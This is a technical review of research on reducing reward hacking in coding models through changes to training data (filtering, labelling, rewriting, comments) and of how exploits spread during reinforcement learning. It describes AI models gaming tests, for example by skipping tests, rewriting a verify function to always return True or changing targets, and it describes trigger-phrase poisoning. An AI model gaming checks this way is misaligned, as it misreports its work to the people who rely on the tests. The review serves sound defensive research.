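Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters and scattered a warning marker through harmful passages at 5% of the positions. When the model generates text, a search procedure considers several continuations at each step and discards the half that seem most likely to lead to the marker. This steers the model away from harmful text without a "good" label in the prompt. After safety training and then unrelated fine-tuning on maths problems, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with about 30% when the marker appeared only in fine-tuning.

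The best time to introduce such measures seems to depend on how the developer means to use them. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that starting at the beginning of pretraining made models safest with the search procedure, while starting in the middle was better for ordinary text generation. A developer who plans to use a label for test-weakening code to steer the model would therefore probably do better to introduce it before midtraining, though both studies concern harmful requests rather than code.

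Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a formula that explains why a missing label is a problem. A model without one has to infer from the context which kind of text it is reading. If f stands for the kind of text, the probability of the next token is:

```text
p(next | context) = Σ p(next | context, f) · p(f | context),  summed over f
```

Suppose a model skips half of failing tests in "bad" mode and none in "good" mode. If it gives "bad" a probability of 4%, it will skip 2% of failing tests. If it has just read several skipped tests and raises that probability to 60%, it will skip 30%. When the label is supplied, the model doesn't have to guess which mode applies.

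An ordinary label is itself text, and the text around it can outweigh it. Castillo and colleagues therefore built a 3-billion-parameter model with a separate channel for labels that the text cannot alter. They also spliced documents together during training, so that the preceding text predicted what came next less reliably and the model had to rely on the channel. The model withstood adversarial prompts that defeated other ways of steering comparable models. This would help an agent working in code that contains skipped tests, but it offers no obvious protection against reinforcement learning, which changes how the model responds to the channel.

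### Rewriting the code

The best-known argument against plain removal comes from the other half of Maini and colleagues' work. They measured how often models complied with harmful requests after the same maths fine-tuning, this time without relying on the marker. A model trained on raw web text complied with 38.8% of them, while one trained on only the safest text complied with 43.8%, perhaps because it had never seen how to respond to anything unsafe. Adding rewritten versions of moderately harmful text, which explained the risks, lowered the rate to 33.6%. Refusal examples lowered it to 25.1%, and educational texts about why the requests were harmful lowered it to 20.0%.

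By analogy, a model that has never seen an evasive skip might handle a failing test badly. The analogy is loose, because keeping only the safest web text is a much harsher filter than removing one kind of test, and it leaves far fewer examples of good behaviour in awkward situations. If only evasive skips were removed, most of the corpus would still show programmers repairing their code. But the result suggests that showing a model the right response works better than only removing the wrong one.

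Rewriting code is already routine at large scale. Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite Python files, first for style and then to make them efficient and self-contained. They then continued pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture that included the rewritten files. This model scored 17 points higher on HumanEval than the same model trained with Stack-Edu, a dataset filtered to remove low-quality files. The rewriting took 1.22 times as much computation as having the same language model score the files. A developer who already uses a language model to judge files could therefore rewrite the flagged ones with fairly little extra computation.

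NVIDIA used a language model to rephrase all of its raw Python code for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). A lab that does this could add an instruction about evasive tests to the rephrasing prompt at almost no extra cost.

Rewriting is hard to get right, as a more recent project shows. Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026), in *CodeAlchemy*, rewrote 45.7 million files of middling quality in 15 languages. Under their prompt, the model must write bug-free code with comprehensive unit tests and no silent failures, which might replace many evasive tests without anyone having to find them first. But the model must also preserve all the original functionality and skip tests that depend on things like the network or the file system. The rewrites can also add mocks for missing dependencies. A model could follow all of these instructions and still produce weak tests.

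Gupta and colleagues executed the code for some other parts of their dataset, but they don't mention doing so for these rewrites. When they ran their generated programming problems, about 28% failed. A failure rate near that would be serious for test-weakening code. If the rewriting model kept the faulty median function and wrote a new test that expected 3, the result would be worse than the original, because the skipped test at least shows that something is wrong.

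Rewriting can also introduce unintended changes. When Gupta and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter model on rewritten code alone, it scored 40.9 on HumanEval, compared with 28.7 for raw code. But on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, it scored 5.6 instead of 58.7. The rewrites had tidied up function names, so the model gave its functions names that MBPP's tests didn't call. An equal mixture of raw and rewritten code scored 60.3 on MBPP but only 30.5 on HumanEval. Mixing in raw code would also bring back the skipped tests, unless the developer had filtered them out first.

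Rewriting only the flagged lines would avoid most of this. In a commit, the developer could keep the failing test and replace only the programmer's response to it. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) tested a similar idea on ordinary text by training a model on rewritten continuations of existing passages. The model did better on safety evaluations, but the overall quality of its text didn't improve. Replacing only the response is probably the most useful form of rewriting for test-weakening code, because models will encounter failing tests again in reinforcement learning.

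### Adding a comment

A comment is easier to get right than a repair because it only has to identify what is wrong. There is some evidence that changing comments alone can affect a model trained on the code. *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (2025) replaced the human comments in a code dataset with ones from a language model and retrained a small code model, CodeT5, on the result. The retrained model was better at summarising, generating and translating code. However, the new comments described the code rather than criticising it.

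The closest experiment to adding critical comments used ordinary documents. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a language model write first-person reflections, averaging 53 tokens, that judged a passage against a written set of values. They inserted these into about 10% of the documents, which added only 0.55% to the training data, and trained models of up to 3 billion parameters. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also added synthetic text. Like the first study, it needed no new training algorithm, and it found only a marginal effect on general ability.

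Two details of Minder and colleagues' design would suit skipped tests. They annotated as much harmless text as harmful text, so that the model didn't learn to reflect only when something was wrong. A developer could likewise explain why legitimate skips are fine, which would teach the model to distinguish them from illegitimate ones. They also computed the loss only on the reflections when adding them late in training, so the model learned to criticise harmful text without being trained to produce it at that stage.

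Models trained with reflections from the start followed the written values better than models given reflections at the end. They also did better on moral dilemmas not covered in training, where the gap in risky choices was 19 percentage points for the larger model. Late reflections were enough for resisting attempts to talk the model into harmful answers. It isn't obvious which of these is more like resisting a rewarded shortcut. The benefits shrank when the fine-tuning examples didn't match the character in the reflections, so a developer who adds comments about tests should probably use similar language in post-training.

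### Correcting the model's own hacks

The closest case from a working lab is the midtraining data for *MiMo-V2.6*, which included corrected versions of the model's own hacks. The revised reasoning keeps the original mistake recognisable and explicitly corrects it, much like code that shows a skipped test, a comment criticising the skip, and then a repair.

In one hack Xiaomi documents, the model had to fix a bug in pytest that broke imports on Windows. It decided to look for a more recent fix, installed a newer release and inspected its source code. In a corrected version of this example, the model might recognise that the newer release contains the answer, abandon the idea and go back to the code it was given.

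Xiaomi reports an improvement in alignment but gives no separate measurement of it. It also cleaned up its training environments and gave no reward to rollouts it had confirmed as hacks, so a low rate of hacking in the finished model wouldn't show what the midtraining examples had contributed. The hacks Xiaomi illustrates are all ways of finding a published fix, and none weakens a test. The case is therefore a useful precedent for the method but very weak evidence about its effect on test-weakening code.

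One clear advantage of this method over treating human code is that its examples resemble the rollouts reinforcement learning will produce. But a developer has to observe a hack before correcting it, whereas a filter can act on human code before any model has copied it.

Training on examples that begin with a mistake is also risky, because if the loss covers the faulty step, the model learns to produce that step as well as the correction. In an environment where the hack works, rollouts that leave out the correction will earn the reward, and reinforcement learning will favour them. Masking the faulty step from the loss should reduce this risk.

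### Whether labels keep the knowledge and lose the habit

The main argument for labels is that they let a model learn about bad code without learning to write it by default. The model may well need that knowledge to review code or monitor another model for cheating, and a developer could prompt it with the "bad" label to generate examples for training a classifier.

The evidence that labelling preserves more knowledge than removal is weak. On a set of language-understanding tasks, Korbak and colleagues' toxicity models averaged 72.1 with ordinary pretraining, 71.4 with labels and 71.0 with filtering. The difference between labels and filtering is about as large as the variation between runs. The tasks also don't measure whether a model can recognise toxic text, which is the kind of knowledge labels are supposed to preserve. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, filtering scored higher than labelling.

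Removing test-weakening code would probably destroy less knowledge than removing toxic text does, because legitimately skipped tests and articles about software testing would stay in the corpus. The corpus would mostly lose examples of people weakening tests, which the developer wants to remove anyway. The argument for labels is stronger if the detector is imprecise, because removal would then also take out a lot of legitimate code.

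Imprecise labels cause a different problem. In the earlier example, only 20% of the files that matched a rule were evasive. If the developer labelled all of them "bad", the model would learn that "bad" mostly means "contains a skip", and when asked for good code it might fail to skip a test that can't run on Windows. Mislabelling is easier to undo than removal, because the developer can stop using the label, whereas the model never read the removed files.

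To keep the habit of weakening tests separate, the label also has to be in the prompt when the model works, and prompts for coding agents don't normally start with "good". Maini and colleagues kept their marker meaningful by adding some marked examples to instruction tuning. A developer who labels code would need to do something similar and then put the label in the reinforcement learning prompts. Without the label, whether the model weakens tests would again depend on the rest of the context.

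### Whether reinforcement learning brings the habit back

The main objection to labels is that the test reward doesn't depend on them. Suppose every prompt in reinforcement learning starts with "good", and one rollout in sixteen passes by skipping the test while the others fail. Its advantage is 15/16, as in the earlier example, and the update increases

```text
log p(rollout | "good", task)
```

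in proportion to that advantage. In other words, training makes the model more likely to skip tests when the prompt asks for good code. After enough of these updates the label will no longer mean what it meant in pretraining. Preventing the model from writing "bad" won't help, because it can skip a test without writing that word.

Removal has the same weakness, since it doesn't change the reward either. But labelling could be worse, because a model trained on labelled data has already learned a general "bad" mode. Reinforcement learning might need only a small change to switch that mode on, and the model might then write vacuous assertions and special-case tests as well as skip them, whereas a model trained on filtered data would have to learn each trick separately.

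In the simple growth model, labelling and removal might give the same starting exploit rate but different growth rates. If exploits start at one in ten thousand rollouts and their odds double every ten steps, they reach half of all rollouts after about 133 steps. If the "bad" mode made the odds double every five steps, they would reach half after about 66.

This objection is serious, but it rests on a guess about how models store what they learn. If labels keep skips out of the rollouts for long enough, the model may learn to solve the tasks honestly first. Unlike removal, labels also let a developer run reinforcement learning under the "bad" label and use the finished model under the "good" one, in the hope that any cheating stays attached to "bad".

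The experiments on labels so far can't settle this, because none rewarded the behaviour that the label was meant to suppress. Maini and colleagues' model kept most of its safety through fine-tuning on maths, but that training neither rewards nor penalises complying with harmful requests. Training a model against a test suite that counts skipped tests as passes, by contrast, would reward it for skipping tests.

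Deciding between the two views would require training three models that differ only in whether the flagged code was left untouched, removed or labelled. All three would then go through reinforcement learning in an environment where skipping a test earns the reward. If the labelled and filtered models start out skipping tests at the same rate, and that rate rises equally in both, the stored "bad" mode has done no harm. The objection would be right if the labelled model starts low and then climbs faster, especially if other kinds of test-weakening increase along with the skips.

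A check that takes less compute is to sample the labelled model under both labels after reinforcement learning. If it still skips far fewer tests under "good" than under the other label, the separation has persisted. Training another model with randomly shuffled labels would also help test whether any benefit comes from what the labels mean.

### Choosing a treatment

Nobody has compared the treatments on test-weakening code, so the ratings in this table are judgements based on how each treatment works and on related experiments. For now, the choice of treatment has to be based on how precise the detector is and whether the finished model should know about evasive tests.

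| Treatment | Imprecise detector | Precise detector | Knowledge wanted later | Knowledge not wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the file | Poor: loses many legitimate files | Good: simple and cheap | Weak: the examples are gone | Strongest |
| Downweight it | Good: legitimate files still count for something | Little advantage over removal | Fair: some of the signal remains | Fair: some of the habit remains |
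| Mask the offending tokens | Fair: a mistake costs a line, not a file | Good, if it finds the exact lines | Good: the model still reads them | Weak |
| Label it | Fair: reversible, but the model may avoid legitimate skips | Good | Strongest, if the label keeps its meaning | Poor: leaves a "bad" mode to reactivate |
| Rewrite the code | Risky: may "repair" legitimate skips | Good, if somebody runs the result | Fair: teaches the repair but not the fault | Good |
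| Add a comment | Good, if it can also explain why a skip is legitimate | Good, with the skip itself masked | Good: explains the fault | Weak: the skip is still there |

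## Estimating whether reinforcement learning would find the exploits anyway

All the treatments aim to lower the starting exploit rate, p0. How much that helps depends on the number of rollouts, because even a rare exploit will probably turn up in enough attempts, and on how fast the reward then makes the exploit common. Simple algebra gives rough estimates of both effects.

### The chance of at least one exploit

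If a rollout contains a rewarded exploit with probability p0, it contains none with probability 1 − p0. For N independent rollouts, the chance that none of them contains one is (1 − p0)^N. The chance of at least one is therefore:

```text
P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p0)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−p0·N)
```

The approximation works well when p0 is small. The expected number of exploits in N rollouts is p0·N, and the first one appears after 1/p0 rollouts on average.

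The benchmark in which a model can redefine `run_tests()` gives a realistic value for p0. Before training, a small Qwen model exploited that weakness, or tried to, in 0.09% of its attempts. This is an upper bound on p0, because it includes attempted exploits that earned no reward. The table shows the effect of cutting p0 before a run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts per step, or 51,200 rollouts in total. The second row uses the 45% recall from the earlier worked example and assumes that p0 is proportional to the number of evasive files left in the corpus.

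| Treatment | p0 | Average wait for the first exploit | Expected exploits in the run | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09% | 4 steps | 46 | Over 99.9% |
| Filter with 45% recall | 0.05% | 8 steps | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| Tenfold cut | 0.009% | 43 steps | 4.6 | 99% |
| Hundredfold cut | 0.0009% | 434 steps | 0.46 | 37% |

The last three columns hold p0 fixed during the run, so they leave out any growth after the first exploit.

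Under the same assumption, a tenfold cut requires 90% recall and a hundredfold cut requires 99%. Reducing the chance of an exploit to below 5% would require a cut of about 900-fold, or 99.9% recall. Recall could not exceed 50% in the worked example, so a realistic filter would not keep the exploit out of the run at this starting rate.

Larger runs are more likely to find the exploits anyway. Xiaomi's runs make about 25,000 rollouts per step, so two steps contain nearly as many as the whole 200-step run in the example. At that scale, a model with the hundredfold cut would still produce its first exploit after about four steps, the same number as the untreated model in the smaller run.

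A filter with modest recall makes the most difference when the expected number of exploits is around one. Cutting that number from 1 to 0.55 lowers the chance of at least one exploit from 63% to 42%. Cutting it from 46 to 25 leaves an exploit almost certain, and if the number is 0.01, an exploit is unlikely with or without the filter. The same filter could therefore fail to stop a common trick but help against a rarer one in the same run.

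### How fast an exploit spreads

One rewarded exploit produces one small update, which is a long way from a model that cheats routinely. A two-choice model gives a sense of how long the growth takes. It assumes that:

- the model either exploits the tests, with probability p, and earns 1, or makes an honest attempt that fails and earns 0;
- a single adjustable number z sets this probability, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so that z is the log of the odds of an exploit;
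- updates are small and follow their average direction, without the luck of individual samples.

A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. So p grows at p(1 − p) times the rate at which training raises z, and that rate depends on the algorithm.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular algorithms all push up the probability of a rewarded answer, but on different scales. The plain policy gradient, which is the simplest method, pushes up p itself. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and with large groups this amounts to pushing up the arcsine of √p. In the two-choice model, with η as the learning rate, these lead to the first two lines below:

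```text
                         growth of p            while p is small    wait until exploits are common
plain policy gradient    η [p(1 − p)]^2         ≈ η p^2             ≈ 1 / (η p0)
GRPO, large groups       η [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)     ≈ η p^(3/2)         ≈ 2 / (η √p0)
replicator-type          η p(1 − p)             ≈ η p               ≈ ln(1/p0) / η
```

Integrating the middle column gives the waits. With the plain policy gradient, for example, 1/p falls at a constant rate η, so it takes a time of about 1/(η p0) to fall from 1/p0 to a small number.

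Under the plain policy gradient, a rare exploit spreads slowly because the model seldom produces it, so z seldom rises, and because a given rise in z adds little to p when p is small. GRPO partly makes up for this by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. When few rollouts earn the reward, the standard deviation is small (about √p), so the division enlarges the update. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same 3/2 power for a model learning correct answers from a perfect checker. Here the exploit takes the place of the correct answer because the tests reward it.

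The third line is named after the replicator equation in evolutionary biology, in which a type spreads according to how far its fitness exceeds the average. Under this rule, the odds of an exploit grow by a constant factor per step, as in the earlier example where they doubled every ten steps. Rad and colleagues obtain this form by holding the advantages fixed and penalising each update for moving the model away from its previous version. Davis and Recht mention an alternative, dividing by the variance of the rewards, which gives the same growth.

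The next table shows how many times longer an exploit would take to reach half of all rollouts if p0 were reduced from 0.09%.

| Update rule | Filter with 45% recall | Tenfold cut | Hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 1.8 | 10 | 99 |
| GRPO, large groups | 1.3 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Replicator-type | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

So the same filter could nearly double the wait or barely change it, depending on the algorithm.

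Real groups are usually too small for the GRPO row to apply from the start. With 16 rollouts per task and a p0 of 0.09%, only about one group in 70 contains an exploit. In the other groups every rollout fails, so they produce no update. When a group contains one exploit, its normalised advantage is √15, or about 3.9. The average push on z is therefore proportional to p, as under the plain policy gradient, but 3.9 times as strong. The wait then grows as 1/p0 until exploits are common enough to appear in most groups. Davis and Recht's formula for groups of limited size gives the same result. Reducing p0 by filtering would therefore delay the exploits more than the large-group formula suggests. However, popular optimisers also rescale updates according to the size of recent ones, which could speed up the growth of a rare exploit again.

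In all three versions, the exploit eventually takes over, so a lower p0 only delays it. Some training setups penalise the model for drifting too far from a fixed reference model, usually the one it started as. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses GRPO with a reference model and proves that the success rate settles above the reference model's. If the exploit is the only way to succeed, it will become more common than it was at the start even with the filter, but the filter might lower the level at which it settles.

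### Tasks the model already solves

The two-choice model assumes that honest attempts always fail. If they pass with probability s, an exploit earns only 1 − s more than an honest attempt on average. On a task that the model solves 90% of the time, that lead is 0.1, and at 99% it is 0.01. GRPO's normalisation recovers some of the difference. While exploits are rare, Rad and colleagues' equation becomes:

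```text
growth of p ≈ η √((1 − s)/s) · p^2
```

The square root is 3 when the model succeeds on 10% of its honest attempts, 1 at 50%, a third at 90% and a tenth at 99%. An exploit therefore spreads about thirty times as fast at 10% as at 99%. The p² also makes the wait grow as 1/p0, even in large groups, because a mix of honest passes and failures keeps the standard deviation from shrinking.

The effect is even stronger in small groups. If the model solves a task 99% of the time, the other 15 rollouts in a group will all pass in 86% of cases, and an exploit in that group gains nothing.

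Rad and colleagues also analyse GRPO when several kinds of answer earn the full reward, and find that the kind most common at the start eventually crowds out the others. This suggests that a filter could sometimes affect whether a model ends up exploiting the tests, as well as when. Suppose that, without a filter, a model solves a task honestly in 1% of rollouts and exploits the tests in 1.5%. The exploit should eventually crowd out the honest solution. A filter with 45% recall might cut the exploit rate to about 0.8%, in which case the reverse should happen.

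The analysis treats each task separately, which probably makes filtering look better than it is. A model can reuse the same skip marker on thousands of tasks, but it has to fix each bug individually. Practice at exploiting the hard tasks could therefore make it more likely to exploit the easy ones, even where it had been solving them honestly.

### Why the starting rate is a poor forecast

Actual training runs do not follow p0 as closely as the algebra implies. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when hacking will take off, found that it did not necessarily take off earlier in models with a higher initial rate of hacking. Even with the same starting model, hacking could take off at very different times depending on details such as the learning rate and the order of the training tasks. A developer who compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one therefore has to train both in exactly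 the same way, because a difference in training could hide the filter's effect.

How soon reinforcement learning finds an exploit also depends on the kind of exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models that learned to exploit various biases in how a grader scored their answers. Hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, depending on the bias. It tended to begin later when the feature the grader favoured seldom appeared alongside real success at the task, since the model then had to explore more before discovering that the feature raised its score. If this carries over to code, special-casing tests might begin sooner than skipping them, because a program with one special case can still solve much of the task properly.

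### How much exposure reinforcement learning needs

The estimate so far assumes that p0 is proportional to the number of evasive files, which may well be wrong. A model might need some minimum amount of exposure before reinforcement learning can build on it, or a few files might teach it nearly as much as thousands. Nobody has measured this relationship for test-weakening code, but several experiments have measured it for ordinary reasoning skills.

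The clearest evidence for a minimum level of pretraining exposure comes from Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of invented arithmetic problems. Most of the problems were about animals in a zoo and needed between 2 and 20 operations. A small share were about schools and needed only two. They then used reinforcement learning on problems of every length, half of them about schools. Reinforcement learning failed to teach the models to solve long school problems when school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, but it succeeded at 1%, even on problems with 20 operations.

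The 1% threshold may not apply to test-weakening code. If it did, an imperfect filter would only have to push evasive code below 1%, but the filter would also be unnecessary, because such code is presumably far below 1% of any general pretraining corpus already. Models still find ways to weaken tests. Adding a skip marker is also much easier than solving a 20-operation problem in an unfamiliar setting, so it may need far less preparation.

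The threshold changed when Zhang and colleagues used different examples. In another experiment, school problems again made up 0.1% of pretraining but covered the full range from 2 to 20 operations. The models then learned to solve school problems even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. How much a filter's missed files matter could therefore depend on what they show. This fits the earlier suggestion that commits may do more harm than standalone files.

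*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) makes a similar distinction between having the parts of a solution and being able to produce the whole. In its experiments, some small language models could carry out every step of a task separately but never produced a complete solution during training, and reinforcement learning failed to improve them. A modest number of worked examples was enough for reinforcement learning to start working. A filter leaves the parts in place but removes some of the examples that combine them in response to a failure. This might prevent an exploit with many steps, but a one-line skip requires so little combining that the model could easily stumble on it.

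### Experiments that changed the data first

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, come closest to the design the filtering proposal needs because they changed the data in continued pretraining and then ran reinforcement learning. They had noticed a difference between two models with 3 billion parameters that were given the same training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. Both started out poorly, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Qwen already showed useful behaviors that Llama mostly lacked, such as checking its work and abandoning approaches that failed.

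Gandhi and colleagues then used a language model to sort mathematical web pages by whether they showed these habits. They rewrote both groups in the same question-and-answer format and continued pretraining a separate copy of Llama on 8.3 million tokens of each. After reinforcement learning, the copy trained on pages with the habits matched Qwen, while the other improved only a little.

The experiment is good evidence that a habit in the training text can determine what reinforcement learning later amplifies. It is weaker evidence for filtering, because Llama lacked the habits to begin with and the experiment added them. It didn't test whether removing examples of a habit from a model's data would prevent the habit from developing. The 8.3 million tokens were also undiluted and came just before reinforcement learning. If late, concentrated examples are especially effective, the evasive files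 that a filter misses in midtraining may do more harm than those it misses in pretraining.

Gandhi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on worked examples that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers, and it improved as much as it did with correct examples. This makes missed files more worrying because, by analogy, an evasive commit might teach a model to respond to failing tests by weakening them, even if that particular trick would earn no reward in the training environment. But reinforcement learning suppressed some of the added habits when they didn't help with the game. If weakening tests never earns reward, the habit may fade without any filter.

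Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, controlled all of the pretraining data by training models from scratch. The data combined mathematical text with up to three sets of solved problems, each in its own recognisable format. Two of the sets had solutions written as code, and one had solutions in ordinary language. After pretraining, a model used a mixture of these formats. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics then made it settle on one, usually within a single pass through the problems.

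Reinforcement learning sometimes favoured a format that the model had initially used less often than another. One model with 150 million parameters started with 62% of its answers in one code format and 28% in another, but ended up using the second almost exclusively. The second format was also more accurate, so the reward could explain the change. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining. The new model started with a similar mixture of answers, but the first format became dominant, even though its answers were less accurate.

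Two models with nearly the same starting mixture settled on different kinds of output because their pretraining data differed, which is a problem for any estimate based on p0 alone. A filter could help in ways that measuring p0 would miss, or a model with a low p0 could still move quickly to the exploit. Model size also mattered. A model with 1 billion parameters settled on ordinary language, while a smaller one trained on the same data settled on code, so results from small filtered models may not carry over to large ones.

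However, Zhao and colleagues' models saw each format in a large share of their training data, whereas evasive test code is rare in a corpus. In their experiments, a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model also preserved some of the losing format without reducing final accuracy. Such a penalty might preserve honest attempts at a task as an exploit becomes more common.

### Percentages and counts

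Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a deliberate attack needed roughly the same number of documents regardless of model and corpus size. Under a fixed percentage threshold, by contrast, larger corpora could tolerate more evasive files. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the documents were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

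If test-weakening code works the same way, a filter has to be almost perfect. The filter in the earlier worked example left 6,600 of 12,000 evasive files in the corpus, 26 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. Getting below 250 would take a recall of about 98%, and getting below 100 would take more than 99%. As corpora grow, the filter would need even higher recall to leave the same number of files behind.

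Test-weakening code probably has a weaker effect than these planted documents. The trigger phrase appeared only in the poisoned documents, so no other text taught the model a different way to continue after it. Failing tests, however, are common in public code, and people usually fix the program. Each commit that weakens a test therefore competes with many that fix the code, and the share of such commits among responses to failing tests probably matters more than their total count. When Souly and colleagues kept training on clean data, a second attack, which made the model switch from English to German, gradually weakened. They did not test whether either attack would survive realistic post-training or whether reinforcement learning would amplify it.

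The count may still be the better guide for exploits with a distinctive cue. A few hundred web pages explaining how to fool one grading tool would resemble the planted documents, because little else in the corpus would mention that tool. Missing a handful of these pages is probably harmless, but missing several hundred may not be. For ordinary skipped tests, a filter with 45% recall should reduce the habit somewhat, although the discovery formula suggests that the habit will still appear in a long training run.

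### Exploits without an intention to cheat

The estimates also assume that exploits come from a habit that filtering or relabelling can change. EleutherAI's search for words such as "cheat" in its model's reasoning suggests that many early exploits do not. The share of exploits without such words fell during training, from 3 of only 4 (75%) to 35 of 56 (62.5%) and, much later, 32 of 192 (16.7%). When such words did appear, the first one also came earlier in the reasoning as training went on, typically 74% of the way through at the point with 56 exploits and 41% of the way through at the last point.

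EleutherAI concluded that the early exploits looked accidental and only later ones looked deliberate. Both would receive the same reward, so reinforcement learning would make both more likely.

This weakens the idea that a developer can prevent reward hacking by removing an "intent to cheat" from the training data. If 62.5% of the exploits behind a p0 of 0.09% are accidental, preventing every deliberate one would lower p0 only to about 0.056%. In the run with 256 rollouts per step, the first exploit would then appear after about 7 steps instead of 4. Training could still reinforce the accidental exploits, and the model could later start to plan them.

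The evidence is limited, though, because the model learned by supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning might find different exploits first. Each problem also came with a hint about the weakness in its checker, and a model could follow the hint without describing this as cheating. A word search can miss a plan that uses none of the listed words. Four exploits are also too few to support a percentage.

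If early exploits in reinforcement learning are also often accidental, a filter would have to target both sloppy and evasive special-casing, and so remove much more code.

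## Experiments that seeded or removed reward hacking before reinforcement learning

Several teams have changed what a model learned before reinforcement learning and then counted how often it cheated. Most added exploits. Khalifa and colleagues also removed them, so their experiments in the Countdown-Code environment are the closest thing to a test of filtering.

### A task with two ways to pass

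Khalifa and colleagues turned Countdown, the number game, into a tiny coding project with two files, shown here in simplified form:

```python
# solution.py
numbers = [6, 83, 96, 10]
target = 57
expr = None        # the model fills this in

# test.py
def verify_solution(numbers, target, expr):
    ...            # is expr valid, and does it equal target?
```

The model returns both files, so it can edit either one. An honest answer sets `expr` to `83 - 96/6 - 10`, which uses each number once and equals 57. A model that can't find this answer can easily cheat by rewriting `verify_solution` to always return `True`, or by changing the target to a number it knows how to reach. Either way, the test passes and the model earns the reward. Since the original problem is simple arithmetic, Khalifa and colleagues could check exactly which rewarded answers were wrong.

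Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 worked answers from OpenAI's o4-mini for fine-tuning. The model sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, although nobody had asked it to. The researchers then kept only the answers that passed the test, a common way to clean such data, which unintentionally kept the successful hacks because they passed too. These hacks made up about 1.2% of the remaining 15,599 examples, or roughly 190.

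### Seeded and unseeded models

Khalifa and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on eight Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack without seeding. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on examples from o4-mini and ran reinforcement learning again.

These models almost never hacked at the start, but several learned to within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked in up to 80–90% of rollouts during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B hacked in 96% of its answers when it always chose the most likely next token, and in 85% when it sampled at random, as models normally do during training. The 96% figure is therefore higher more because of how the model generated its answers than because of further learning.

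Because p0 was near zero, it would have differed little between a seeded model and an unseeded one before reinforcement learning. Measuring p0 may therefore not reveal whether a filter worked.

The same examples had little effect on some models. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all, and the hacking rates of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in pretraining or post-training might explain this, but they didn't test it. A level of contamination that is harmless in one model may therefore be harmful in another of the same size.

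In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, the true reward fell as hacking spread, so the models had stopped solving problems that they could previously solve. Their ability to solve problems honestly did not protect them once an exploit that worked on every problem became common. This is evidence against the idea that delaying hacking protects a model by giving it time to learn the task honestly.

### Later hacking or less of it

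The closest evidence on whether filtering would reduce reward hacking or only delay it comes from the comparison described earlier, in which Khalifa and colleagues used fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples with 5%, 10% or 20% hacks. The 5% share only delayed hacking in Llama-3.2-3B, but it lowered the plateau to about 19% in Qwen2.5-3B and 40% in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, compared with 45–52% for the larger shares.

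A filter with 50% recall would cut 10% to roughly 5%. On these figures, it would more than halve the plateau in one model, lower it slightly in another, and delay reward hacking in the third.

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share of hacks causes the difference, whereas Souly and colleagues found that a fixed number of planted documents is enough. But because the sets are the same size, the 20% set also contains four times as many hacks as the 5% set, so this comparison can't show whether the share or the number of hacks is responsible.

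In two experiments, Llama-3.2-3B hacked more often after fine-tuning on fewer but more concentrated hacks. It hacked in about 80% of rollouts after fine-tuning on 100 hacks among 2,000 examples, compared with fewer than 20% after fine-tuning on about 190 hacks among 15,599. However, the larger set also had about eight times as many honest examples, which may have reduced hacking simply by making the model better at Countdown. If honest examples do dilute the bad ones, that is encouraging for a corpus in which most programmers repair their code.

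Establishing a difference in when hacking begins also takes several runs. *SimHack* includes ten runs for each of eight training set-ups. It used the median onset in five runs of a set-up to predict the median in the other five, and the error averaged 24%, even though the two groups differed only by chance. A filter that delayed hacking by 10% or 20% would therefore be hard to distinguish from random variation.

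### Taking the hacks out

Khalifa and colleagues then removed every hack from o4-mini's examples, which cut about 1% of the data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the rest and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero for the whole run. The true reward settled at about 0.78, the best result of any method they tried, including penalties and special prompts during reinforcement learning.

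This is a striking result for filtering, but Qwen2.5-7B was a favourable case. It had not hacked before Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned it, so removing the hacks only restored its original behaviour. Qwen2.5-3B would have been a harder test because it had found an exploit without any examples. Clean fine-tuning might have made it good enough at Countdown that it had less to gain from cheating, or might have made no difference.

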